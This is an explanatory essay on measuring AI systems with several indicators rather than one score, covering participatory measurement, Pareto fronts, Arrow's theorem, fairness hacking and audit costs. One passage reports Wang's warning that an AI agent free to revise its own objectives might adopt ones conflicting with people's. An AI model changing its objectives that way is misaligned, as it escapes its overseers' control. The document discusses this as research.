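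A vote may not protect the people who need the measure most. If two applicants in every hundred are blind, a panel of fifty that mirrors the applicants has one blind member, and the majority might care more about keeping the test short. Lundgard says that democratic participation doesn't mean majority rule and that the process must be sensitive to minority interests, but none of the five steps ensures this. One solution would be to let screen-reader users set the thresholds for anything that depends on a screen reader.

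Critics also worry that institutions will consult people and then do what they had already planned. Lundgard cites Robeyns's reply that the capability approach is flexible enough to include theories about power. That is true, but this flexibility gives an applicant on the panel no power over the employer that invited her. Lundgard also says that participants may conclude that a system should not be built at all. Unless the employer has promised in advance to accept that conclusion, it can launch the test anyway.

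### Lowered expectations

Sen's worry about people who have learned to want little also applies to a mixed measure, which can be distorted by what such people want (philosophers call this an adaptive preference). Applicants who expect little may give ratings that are too high. Lundgard adds that when people choose what to measure, they may also unconsciously play down capabilities they have never had. A panel whose members have never reached a human recruiter might not think to ask for one.

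Jenkins and Nericcio make the same complaint about well-being surveys, in which people under despotic governments or in war-torn countries sometimes report that their lives are going very well. They observe that theorists usually respond by adding an objective requirement, such as a measure of political freedom.

A mixed measure has such a check built in. Suppose blind applicants give a test 4.2 out of 5, but only 40% of them finish it. The mismatch gives the employer a reason to interview some of these applicants, which the rating alone would not. It doesn't prove that they have adapted to bad treatment, because they may have liked the recruiter, or perhaps only those who finished were willing to answer the survey.

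The opposite danger is that researchers can overrule anybody by calling every inconvenient preference adaptive, and blind people have already had too many experts claim to know what is good for them. If the panel says that contact with a recruiter doesn't matter, the employer could offer it for a few months and ask again. The panel's answer is much harder to dismiss if its members still don't care about the contact after trying it.

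The job seekers in the study by Imteyaz and colleagues showed few signs of low expectations. Several used chatbots or word-cloud software to get past filters, and one refused to use AI tools in the hope of setting a standard for employers. But the researchers recruited only people who had actively looked for work with digital tools in the past year, so they missed anyone who had given up, the people most likely to have stopped expecting anything. An employer that surveys its own applicants will miss them too.

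### Turning comments into numbers

The employer can easily compare a rating of 2.2 with a rating of 3.8, but can't tell from either number that the webcam is the problem. One applicant might give a 2 because of the warnings, and another because a recruiter asked how she lost her sight. The employer should change the software in the first case and speak to the recruiter in the second.

Researchers can keep more of the content by coding the comments, which means sorting them under headings. If 60 of 100 comments about design A mention the webcam, the employer knows where to start. But someone has to decide whether "I felt like a suspect" belongs under "webcam", "respect" or both. In the interviews with job seekers, one researcher coded every transcript, and the others reviewed the codes and settled disagreements by discussion. Imteyaz and colleagues say they put depth of interpretation ahead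 of agreement between independent coders. This is a normal choice in qualitative research, but the resulting codes would be a poor basis for fining an employer, because a second team might have sorted the same interviews differently.

Leaving the comments uncoded avoids the problem but makes comparison and auditing much harder. It is hard to compare 500 comments on one test with 500 on another, and an employer could quote only the kindest ones. The employer could publish the counts along with the anonymised comments, so outsiders could check the sorting. Applicants might then write less freely, particularly anyone who was the only blind applicant that month.

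### A scorecard and an audit

Jenkins and Nericcio propose that buyers and developers fill in a "Human Impact Scorecard". They start with the goals of a field such as medicine or criminal justice, then select the capabilities closest to those goals from a list of twelve and find a metric for each. The list is based on Nussbaum's and Sen's work, with a healthy natural environment added. Jenkins and Nericcio give these illustrative figures for two facial recognition systems at a secure government site:

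| Capability | Metric | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full life | Quality-adjusted life years saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Reported sense of security | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort about privacy | 7/10 | 3/10 |

Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that product A harms privacy much more for a marginal increase in life years. They judge this directly from the figures, because their project doesn't cover how to combine scores. A reader who disagrees can see the exact privacy loss and gain in life years they compared. In another of their examples, about software that predicts reoffending, no trade-off is necessary, because hiring another person to clean data does better on life expectancy, homelessness and employment than hiring one to train the model.

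The scorecard differs from Lundgard's procedure in two important ways. First, Jenkins and Nericcio advise against minimum benchmarks, because people tend to tick the box and stop thinking. An employer might well lose interest in respect once its score reached 0.5, but without a minimum, a buyer can accept 0.3 for respect whenever the other scores are attractive. Second, Jenkins and Nericcio want a non-expert to be able to complete the scorecard in a few hours, and they identify a field's goals by talking to its practitioners. That leaves little room for input from the people whose faces the system scans. The case study records their discomfort as a mark out of ten and doesn't give its cause.

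In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose an internal audit instead. It starts from conversion factors, the conditions that determine what someone can do with a resource. Auditors ask which of these conditions the developers have assumed users have.

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool.
2. Software searches the account for passages that concern conversion factors, using terms chosen by the auditor and other experts.
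3. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and work out whom the tool might leave out.
4. They hold a workshop with the developers to change the design.

Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses a model to select patients based on their medical records. The developers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They may discard scanned paper records because these are full of errors, even though many could come from clinics in poor areas. A patient's test results may be missing because she has no transport to the clinic or because she is monitoring herself carefully at home, and a developer who fills every gap in the same way treats these patients as alike.

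In the hiring test, this audit could reveal the webcam problem before any blind applicant received a warning, because someone would have to write down that the software depends on people looking at the screen. The scorecard would more likely reveal it afterwards, through a low rating. But the audit produces a list of things to fix, not a measure of how well people fare, so a buyer couldn't use it to compare two finished products. It also relies on experts to imagine what users lack. Ratti and Graves call the workshop the most participatory part of the process, but its participants are auditors and developers, not patients. Neither proposal includes a trial on a real system.

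### Twelve people and three sources of health advice

In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a capability measure to real tools, studying how people look for information on sexual and reproductive health with Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, a chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. They took 369 common questions from a birth control website, sorted them into 11 categories and matched each category to capabilities from Nussbaum's list. They then chose four questions, such as whether birth control causes depression.

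Twelve people aged 18 to 62 took part, with three assigned to each question. Each participant spent up to ten minutes with every tool while sharing their screen, assessed it for the relevant capabilities, and was interviewed at the end. The researchers coded the transcripts and linked their findings to the capabilities. They report themes and quotations but don't give any tool a capability score.

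The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. ChatGPT's confident tone persuaded one participant not to bother asking for sources, while another distrusted the tone and wanted to check the sources ChatGPT cited. Zhong and colleagues argue that an average across users would hide such differences. This is a good reason to report results separately for different kinds of user, but the problem comes from combining results across people, and results from a single-valued measure could be separated in the same way.

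The evidence for measuring several goods separately comes from what individual participants said. One found that Google offered a choice of sources but "never taught me how to act", while ChatGPT gave a plain summary that was easier to act on but took away that choice. If he had given each tool a single mark out of ten, the marks could have been equal, and a developer would not have learned that Google needed clearer advice and ChatGPT needed visible sources.

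Zhong and colleagues are less convincing when they say that all three tools would pass conventional tests of usability and accuracy. They report no such tests, and participants complained that Layla's Got You kept repeating itself, which an ordinary usability test would probably have shown too.

The coding is also open to question. A male participant said he could only think about contraceptive coils in the third person, since he would never use one. The researchers coded this as a constraint on bodily integrity, but a man doesn't lose control of his body because a device is made for women. His remark might fit better under learning, or under no capability at all.

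The researchers chose the capabilities themselves, although they recommend that future projects choose them with local communities. They left out two of Nussbaum's ten, other species and play. It is easy to understand why they omitted other species, but in their table they define play, in this context, as being able to experience pleasure, intimacy and joy safely. People looking for advice about sex might have wanted to keep it.

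## How can a system be chosen when several measures disagree?

An employer that keeps several scores separate still has to choose one system. Suppose it can buy any of three hiring systems and scores each from 0 to 1 on two indicators. Accuracy is the share of applicants the system judges correctly, and privacy is the share of applicants' personal details it does not use.

| System | Accuracy | Privacy |
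|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The employer can reject C because B dominates it. The employer can't use dominance to choose between A and B, because A is more accurate and B is more private.

### Ranges of weights

Sen suggests giving each indicator a range of weights, which may be quite wide, because he thinks fixing exact weights is overambitious. The employer then accepts a ranking only if it holds for every combination of weights within those ranges.

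| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

A beats B whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.4. If everyone involved thinks the weight should be between 0.5 and 0.6, they can choose A without agreeing on a figure. If some would go as low as 0.3, A and B remain unranked. Even the wider range achieves more than dominance, because it puts A above C. (The employer only has to check the two ends of a range, since each score rises or falls in a straight line as the weight changes.)

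Sen accepts leaving some pairs unranked: "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." An employer that has to buy a system may find this unhelpful, but it has still learned that it can defend choosing either A or B, but not C.

The range of weights needs a justification, because A no longer always wins if the lower end moves from 0.41 to 0.39. Sen would look to values that are widely shared in a society. He cites a British study of poverty by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley, whose questionnaires found considerable agreement about what people need. Another approach is to ask people to compare examples, which they may find easier than naming weights. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* describes a method called GRIP that keeps every scoring formula that is consistent with such comparisons. In a simplified version, if a panel prefers a system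 that scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.5 on the other measure to one that scores 0.6 on both, the weight on accuracy must be above one third. If the panel also prefers 0.5 on accuracy and 0.8 on the other measure to the reverse, the weight must be below one half. These two answers narrow the range considerably but still don't rank A and B.

### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

Engineers call the options that no other option dominates the Pareto front. Here it consists of A and B.

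Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. Offering a donated liver to sicker patients further away makes access fairer between regions, but longer transport increases the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded results such as total deaths and regional differences in access. They identified the policies on the front and left the choice between them to policymakers.

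A self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment, so its designers have to decide how to trade off competing measures. According to Wang, they usually combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use in a weighted sum, and engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

A developer who tries every possible weight will still miss part of the front if it is non-convex, meaning that it has a dent in it. Suppose the employer finds a fourth system, D, with an accuracy of 0.70 and a privacy score of 0.62. No other system dominates D, so it belongs on the front. But A has a higher weighted sum than D whenever the weight on accuracy is above 0.375, and B has a higher one whenever that weight is below about 0.44. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so no weighted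 sum selects D. On a graph, D lies just below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum selects only the points that a ruler would touch first as it moved in from the top right.

The employer might want D, since it is the only system that scores above 0.6 on both indicators. A defender of weighted sums could suggest randomly assigning 40% of applicants to A and 60% to B. The average scores would then be 0.72 and 0.62, which dominate D's. But two applicants with identical records could get different results, and those assigned to A would have to give up more personal details because of a lottery.

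### Thresholds and the prices behind them

The employer could instead set a threshold of 0.6 for privacy and buy the most accurate system that meets it. This selects D, or B if D is not for sale. The drawback is that privacy above the threshold does not affect the choice, so the employer would choose D over a system with an accuracy of 0.69 and a privacy score of 0.95.

Developers can also build a threshold into training, where they call it a constraint. Suppose they can produce any system on a smooth curve through A and B:

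accuracy = 1 − 2.5 × (privacy − 0.3)²

The developers train the system to maximise accuracy + λ × privacy. The number λ (lambda) is called a multiplier. They start it at zero and raise it for as long as the system misses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the procedure could go like this:

1. When λ is 0, privacy counts for nothing. Training produces a system with perfect accuracy and a privacy score of 0.3.
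2. The system is 0.3 short of the threshold. The developers add four times the shortfall to λ, making it 1.2, and the privacy score rises to 0.54.
3. The shortfall is now 0.06, so λ goes up to 1.44 and privacy to 0.588.
4. After more rounds, λ settles at 1.5, with a privacy score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.775.

The final multiplier gives the trade-off between privacy and accuracy near the threshold, where raising privacy by another 0.01 lowers accuracy by about 0.015. A weighted sum with 60% of the weight on privacy and 40% on accuracy would have selected the same system, so the developers may appear to have put the two measures on a common scale.

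For the most part, the developers haven't decided what privacy is worth, because the multiplier measures only how much accuracy is lost for each unit of privacy gained. If they found better test questions that halved the accuracy lost at every level of privacy, the multiplier would fall to 0.75, although nobody would have changed their mind about privacy. Sometimes no multiplier leads to the right system. If only A, B and D are available, a threshold of 0.6 selects D, but no multiplier does, because A has the highest sum when the multiplier is below 1.5 and B has the highest when it is above 1.5.

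Developers can still end up setting an exchange rate between privacy and accuracy. They might look at the multipliers first and set the privacy threshold at 0.6 because a higher one would sacrifice too much accuracy, in which case they have decided how much accuracy privacy is worth. Or they might choose a threshold that no system can meet, so that λ keeps rising until they cap it. With a cap of 1, training on the curve above would stop at a privacy score of 0.5, and the threshold would act as an ordinary weight. It is a minimum in Nussbaum's sense, one that no surplus elsewhere can offset, only if the developers are prepared to scrap a system that fails to reach it.

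### Letting the indicators vote

Rank aggregation treats each indicator as a voter that ranks the systems. It doesn't need a common scale because it uses only the order of the scores.

The original three systems rank A, B, C on accuracy and B, C, A on privacy. B wins with an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2 for A and 2.5 for C. But if the seller withdraws C, which the employer would never have bought because B is better on both measures, A and B tie at 1.5 each. B therefore beats A on average rank only when C is available.

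The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of this kind can avoid every such problem. If there are at least two voters and three options, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive ordering.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, the result does too.
- No single voter always determines the result.
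- The result for any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Averaging ranks breaks the last condition, as the example with C shows. Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies it but may not produce an ordering. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from published results for language models on a formal logic test, where accuracy should be high and response time and answer length should be low.

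| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, which completes a circle. The researchers found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. Average ranks were unstable in 44 subjects. In world history, for instance, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth.

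Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, had already applied Arrow's theorem to collections of machine learning tests, treating each test as a voter. They studied seven collections that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a collection disagreed, the more its overall ranking could shift after changes that should not matter. For collections that average scores, one such change was to replace part of a test's answer key with random answers. If half the answers in the key to a yes-or-no test become random, accuracies of 90% and 80% fall to about 70% and 65%. The order stays the same, but the gap halves, so the test has less influence on the average. This finding is a problem for supporters of plural measures, because disagreement between indicators is a main reason for having several.

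Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic. Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real indicators follow patterns. Suppose the models can be ordered, perhaps from small to large, so that each indicator ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of indicators, majority voting then never produces a cycle such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

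Across many sets of models and metrics, majority voting produced a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Voting was therefore most reliable when the metrics measured nearly the same thing, which is when using several metrics is least necessary.

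If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. A shortlist seems a reasonable result, since the employer can see from it where a decision is still necessary.

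Voting also weights the measures implicitly. If the employer added three more measures of accuracy that ranked the systems in the same order, A would beat B by four votes to one. Because voting ignores the size of differences, a fall in privacy from 0.9 to 0.1 counts no more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.89. A weighted sum takes size into account, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, but it needs the common scale that voting was meant to avoid. The theorem does not apply to dominance either, because dominance leaves A and B unranked.

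### When people value goods differently

Dominance can conflict with respect for people's values, even though it looks uncontroversial. The economists Pattanaik and Xu identified this conflict in comparisons of living standards (*Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, 2007) and then proved a more general version (*On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, 2008).

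Suppose Nadia's community cares most about health and Omar's cares most about schooling. Each person might have a life that scores 8 for health and 4 for schooling, or the reverse. It seems fair to judge Nadia better off with more health and Omar better off with more schooling. A loss of 0.1 on both indicators should be too small to change either judgement. The following rankings then hold:

1. Nadia with 7.9 for health and 3.9 for schooling is better off than Nadia with 4 and 8, by her community's values.
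2. Nadia with 4 and 8 is better off than Omar with 3.9 and 7.9, by dominance.
3. Omar with 3.9 and 7.9 is better off than Omar with 8 and 4, by his community's values.
4. Omar with 8 and 4 is better off than Nadia with 7.9 and 3.9, by dominance.

Each ranking looks reasonable, but together they form a circle. A regulator that compared applicants in two regions, and let each region decide how much privacy matters, could also end up with circular rankings. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about theories that measure advantage by resources but respect each person's own idea of a good life.

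To avoid the circle, an evaluator has to let a tiny loss reverse a ranking, accept rankings that aren't transitive, stop using dominance between people with different values, or stop deferring to those values. Allowing gaps in the ordering isn't enough, because Pattanaik and Xu's proof doesn't assume that every pair can be ranked. Sen's ranges avoid the problem only if the same range applies to everyone. If that range includes both communities' weights, the rankings in steps 1 and 3 no longer hold, and neither does the judgement that Nadia is better off with more health.

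This cost seems acceptable for a public measure. Sen distinguishes judging people's lives by shared standards from asking how they would judge their own, and thinks each has its uses. A regulator could use one range of weights to compare applicants and separately report how they rate their own situations. A problem would arise only if the regulator merged the two into one ordering.

### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

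In a paper at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise can't recognise hard choices. In a hard choice, such as the one between Raz's two careers, neither option is better and the two are not equal.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds that one option is better or that they tie. A Pareto method leaves both options on the front when the choice is hard, but it also does this for some easy choices. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates because each is better in some respect, yet nobody would find the choice hard. A Pareto method also can't distinguish a hard choice from a tie. Checking whether the agent gives each option a probability of about 50% doesn't help either, since this could equally reflect a tie or a lack of information.

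Wang thinks this matters partly because experts may agree that no exact set of weights is correct, and an agent with exact weights would then misrepresent their view. People may also distrust an agent that finds nothing difficult. Sartre wrote about a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother, and we would worry about someone who found that choice easy.

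Wang's remedy is to give one agent several scoring models with slightly different weights and require their rankings to be unanimous. Wang borrows from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a divided jury. Suppose one model gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 and another gives it 0.5. The first ranks B higher and the second ranks A higher, so the agent reports a hard choice. If A's accuracy rises to 0.92, the rankings still differ, as they should after a small improvement.

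This is close to Sen's method but uses a few weights instead of a whole range. It also suggests that the limitation is less deep than Wang implies by calling it a structural inability, because every member of the jury is an ordinary optimiser. The remedy has the same weakness as Sen's, since whoever selects the jury decides which choices count as hard. If the weights were 0.41 and 0.5, for example, the jury would unanimously choose A.

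Disagreement in the jury is also ambiguous, because a developer who believed that one correct weight existed, but didn't know what it was, might build the same set of models. That approach is called robust optimisation, and Wang distinguishes it from the proposed remedy because robust optimisation treats the problem as missing information. The applicant or employer sees the same split vote either way, so the developer would have to explain whether more research could settle the matter.

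Another objection is that large language models already describe some choices as hard. Wang replies that a model advising a traveller on Lisbon or Barcelona is predicting text, not choosing between cities. This is less convincing when the model is an agent that then books the flight. Wang also replies, more convincingly, that even if we count such models as decision-makers, no study has shown that they can tell a hard choice from a tie or from uncertainty.

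Wang does not test whether the remedy is feasible and admits that it would probably be slower and more expensive. The remedy also only identifies the hard choice, without resolving it. The agent could then ask a person, pick at random or change its own objectives until it had a preference. People sometimes change their objectives when they deliberate, but Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents do so in the same way, and warns that an agent free to revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

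### An accountable process

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) argue that purely quantitative thresholds can't settle hard choices. In their view, developers and those who govern AI systems have a duty to mediate between the people affected, using both numbers and qualitative evidence.

Their main case is a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of public arrest photos. The service wrongly matched some members, and a disproportionate 40% of those were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the police should not use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for high-risk uses.

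A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more real ones. Better data could show how many of each error to expect, but could not settle how many missed suspects would outweigh one wrongful arrest, or whether a city should use facial recognition at all. Dobbe and colleagues note that Amazon was thinking of its agreements with customers, while the ACLU was thinking of vulnerable communities, so they had different ideas of whom the system should protect.

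Dobbe and colleagues want affected people to have formal ways to object during design, training and deployment, and they expect developers to redesign the system in response. For the hiring systems, applicants could object to the privacy indicator because it counts a medical record and a postcode as one personal detail each. An employer would miss this objection if it asked applicants only whether they preferred A or B.

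The proposal is stronger on who should be heard than on who should decide. Amsterdam heard its Participation Council's objections to Smart Check but went ahead with the pilot. A right to object matters more if an outside body can overturn the decision, and that body needs reasons it can test. If the employer states that it chose A because accuracy deserves more than 40% of the weight, applicants can argue that 40% is too high, but they have little to challenge if the employer says only that it considered all the relevant factors.

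## What do many indicators cost?

An employer that reports ten indicators instead of one may still be unable to tell which system is better. It will also find more gaps that arose by chance, and it will have more results to choose from when it wants to look good. Collecting the indicators takes money, personal data and people's time.

### Ten indicators rarely agree

Suppose an employer compares two hiring systems on ten independent indicators, and each system is equally likely to score better on any one of them. The chance that the first system scores better on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The second system has the same chance, so the chance that one system dominates the other is 1 in 512. With two indicators it would be 1 in 2, and with five it would be 1 in 16.

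Looking at more systems doesn't help much. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, and the expected number of pairs in which one system dominates the other is 190/512, or about 0.37. The employer would usually have to keep all twenty on its list.

Real indicators are often correlated, because a well-built system tends to do well on many of them. If one system is better built and each indicator has a 90% chance of favouring it, all ten favour it about 35% of the time. If the chance is 80%, all ten do so about 11% of the time. One system will beat another on every indicator much more often than 1 time in 512, but mostly when the indicators measure much the same thing. Indicators can also be negatively correlated. If a system can protect privacy only by using less information and becoming less accurate, no system will dominate another once the employer measures both privacy and accuracy.

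An obvious way to save money is to drop indicators that are correlated. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* reports that hundreds of well-being indicators exist, that lists share many of them, and that policymakers can't realistically manage 100 or more. It looks at statistical methods for cutting a list to about 20. This is sensible for real duplicates but risky for indicators that usually agree yet diverge for some people. Health costs and illness usually rise together, but the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found lay in the difference between them for Black patients.

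The economist Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that a dashboard without a combined score leaves each official to make a private one. Officials who decide consistently must be ranking the dimensions somehow, and a formula could represent their ranking. Two officials with the same dashboard might then buy different systems, and the public would see neither set of weights. This is a real danger, although the argument doesn't cover an official who thinks neither system is better and just picks one. Fleurbaey is equally critical of a score without a dashboard. If the score falls, everybody wants to know why, and they need the components to find out.

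### False alarms

An auditor who checks ten indicators for six groups, comparing each group with everyone else, runs 60 tests. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of showing a gap when none exists. If the tests are independent and there are no real gaps, the chance that none of the 60 tests shows a gap is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one spurious gap, and would find three on average. The employer might then spend months trying to fix gaps that don't exist.

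Correlation between indicators also lowers the chance of a false alarm. If the ten indicators were perfectly correlated, the 60 tests would amount to six, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. The chance is the same with a single indicator and six groups, so a single-valued measure doesn't remove the problem.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 60 tests, the auditor reports a gap only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.083% of the time. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or below, even if the tests are correlated. But it reduces power, the chance of detecting a real gap. Suppose a hiring test passes 80% of suitable sighted applicants and 70% of suitable screen-reader users, and the auditor has 200 people from each group. An uncorrected test would detect the difference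 about 64% of the time, and a corrected one about 15%. To get back to 64%, the auditor would need about 510 people from each group.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, show the same loss with real data. They trained a model on a health survey to predict how much medical care people use, then looked for gaps on 134 yes-or-no attributes. The results for race, in percentage points, include these:

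| Metric | Gap | 95% interval for one test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no gap at all. Before the correction, all three gaps count as statistically significant. Afterwards, only the gap in demographic parity does. (Meding and Hagendorff's text names the error rate as the survivor, but their figures don't support this.)

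But the estimated gap in equal opportunity is still 12 points, so an auditor who reported "no significant difference" could easily mislead people. The right correction depends on what the auditor set out to test. Someone who chose race in advance, because of a history of discrimination, has no reason to correct for 133 other attributes. A company that wanted to hide a gap could test a hundred irrelevant attributes and correct for all of them.

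### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing tests or results to make an unfair model look fair, or a fair one look unfair. They base the term on p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks significant.

In *intra-metric* hacking, someone keeps the same metric but chooses which attribute to report. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random attributes and a model that was equally accurate for everyone. Some attributes still showed a gap by chance. A critic could cite one of these as proof of bias, while the company could cite an attribute with no gap as proof of fairness.

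In *inter-metric* hacking, someone keeps the same attribute and chooses among metrics. In the health survey, four of twelve metrics pointed to bias against White people and eight to bias against Black people. A company could publish only one of the four, and the figure it published would be correct. The Bonferroni correction doesn't prevent this, because the metrics can disagree even when none of the gaps is due to chance. When Meding and Hagendorff built a very large difference in accuracy into simulated data, three metrics, including demographic parity, still showed no significant bias.

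They recommend that researchers choose the attributes and metrics before seeing the results, justify the choice, and register the plan publicly. They also recommend reporting an interval with every gap and ignoring gaps too small to matter. They are less sure about publishing every metric, since the results may contradict each other, but they accept that this can uncover hidden moral assumptions.

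Inter-metric hacking works by publishing one favorable result and leaving out the rest, so it would be odd to treat it as an argument for using a single number. If the company published all twelve results, readers would see that they conflicted. The best protection seems to be a fixed list of metrics that the company can't shorten after seeing the results.

Companies can also game a combined score. A seller can look for weights that rank its own system first. Even if a regulator sets the weights, a seller can put all its effort into whichever component is easiest to raise.

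A long list of indicators lets a company hide one bad result among fifty good ones. Lundgard accepts that too much context can make a measure hard to read and so weaken oversight. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to report any missed threshold on the first page.

### Small groups and private information

Dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each. If 1,000 people apply for a job and 2% are blind, there are 20 blind applicants, of whom perhaps 10 would do the job well. If a hiring test rejects six of those 10, the false negative rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Even with 100 suitable blind applicants and the same rate, the interval would run from about 50% to 69%. Comparing blind women with blind men, or older blind applicants with younger ones, makes the estimates even less certain.

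Testimony can identify a problem without a large sample. If one blind applicant explains that her screen reader couldn't find the "next" button, the employer can check the button that afternoon.

To calculate any of these rates, the employer must also know who is blind, and some applicants will reasonably not want to say. Suppose half of the screen-reader users in each row of the original hiring table did not disclose that they were blind, and the employer counted them as sighted. The apparent false negative rate for sighted applicants would rise from 20% to 25/75, or 33%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 40 points to 27, even though the test had not improved.

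Each additional attribute, such as religion, health or ethnicity, could also leak, or a manager could misuse it. Publishing results by group can also reveal an individual's result. If only one blind woman under 30 applied, and the employer reports that nobody in that group passed, anyone who knows that she applied learns her result. The employer could withhold figures for groups of fewer than ten, but then the report would also leave out the people whose results averages already hide.

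### Can small organisations afford it?

Asking people what to measure takes time. If a panel of 12 applicants holds six two-hour meetings, that takes 144 hours of their time, or £2,880 at £20 an hour. If two researchers each read 500 comments at three minutes per comment, that takes another 50 hours. Staff also have to find the panel, make the meetings accessible and repeat much of the work whenever the developers redesign the system. Lundgard does not think the employer should save money by measuring very little, since even two indicators may leave out much of what matters when many capabilities are at stake.

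Lundgard answers the objection about cost by saying that the industry can afford it. This is convincing for large companies, but a panel takes about as long to run for a small organisation as for a large one. If the whole process cost £30,000 a year, an employer with a million applicants would pay 3p per applicant, while a town council with 600 applicants would pay £50.

Amsterdam's spending on Smart Check covered much more than measuring fairness, so it is not the price of an audit. But many towns could not afford even the €35,000 the city paid for outside advice.

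Small states have made the same complaint about national statistics. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting in May 2026, Palau's representative, speaking for 39 small island states, warned that "the proliferation of indicators carries real capacity costs and constraints". The group asked for money, training and data support, and asked not to be given additional reporting burdens.

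Spending more money also won't give a small council more blind applicants. Councils that use the same software could pool their results. Twenty councils with ten suitable blind applicants each would have 200 between them. They could also require the seller to pay for one panel that serves them all. Lundgard's reply is stronger if the seller pays, because the cost then falls on the industry. Each council would still need to ask its own residents about local problems, such as whether the nearest library has a screen reader.

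### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The largest recent attempt to choose a list of indicators concerns whole countries. In May 2025, at the request of member states, the UN Secretary-General appointed 14 experts to recommend a small set of indicators to complement a single number, gross domestic product (GDP), which measures the value of what an economy produces. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), appeared the following May and proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators.

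| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, experience of discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, clean drinking water |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people, young people without work or training |

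The experts kept the cost down by taking nearly half of the 31 indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on, but the data still have large gaps. GDP figures come out every quarter, while the average delay for several of the indicators is two to four years. Nearly 80% of countries have data on violence against women by their partners, but only for 2018, so nobody can use the indicator to see whether the problem is easing. Many countries don't regularly run the surveys needed to measure trust or life satisfaction.

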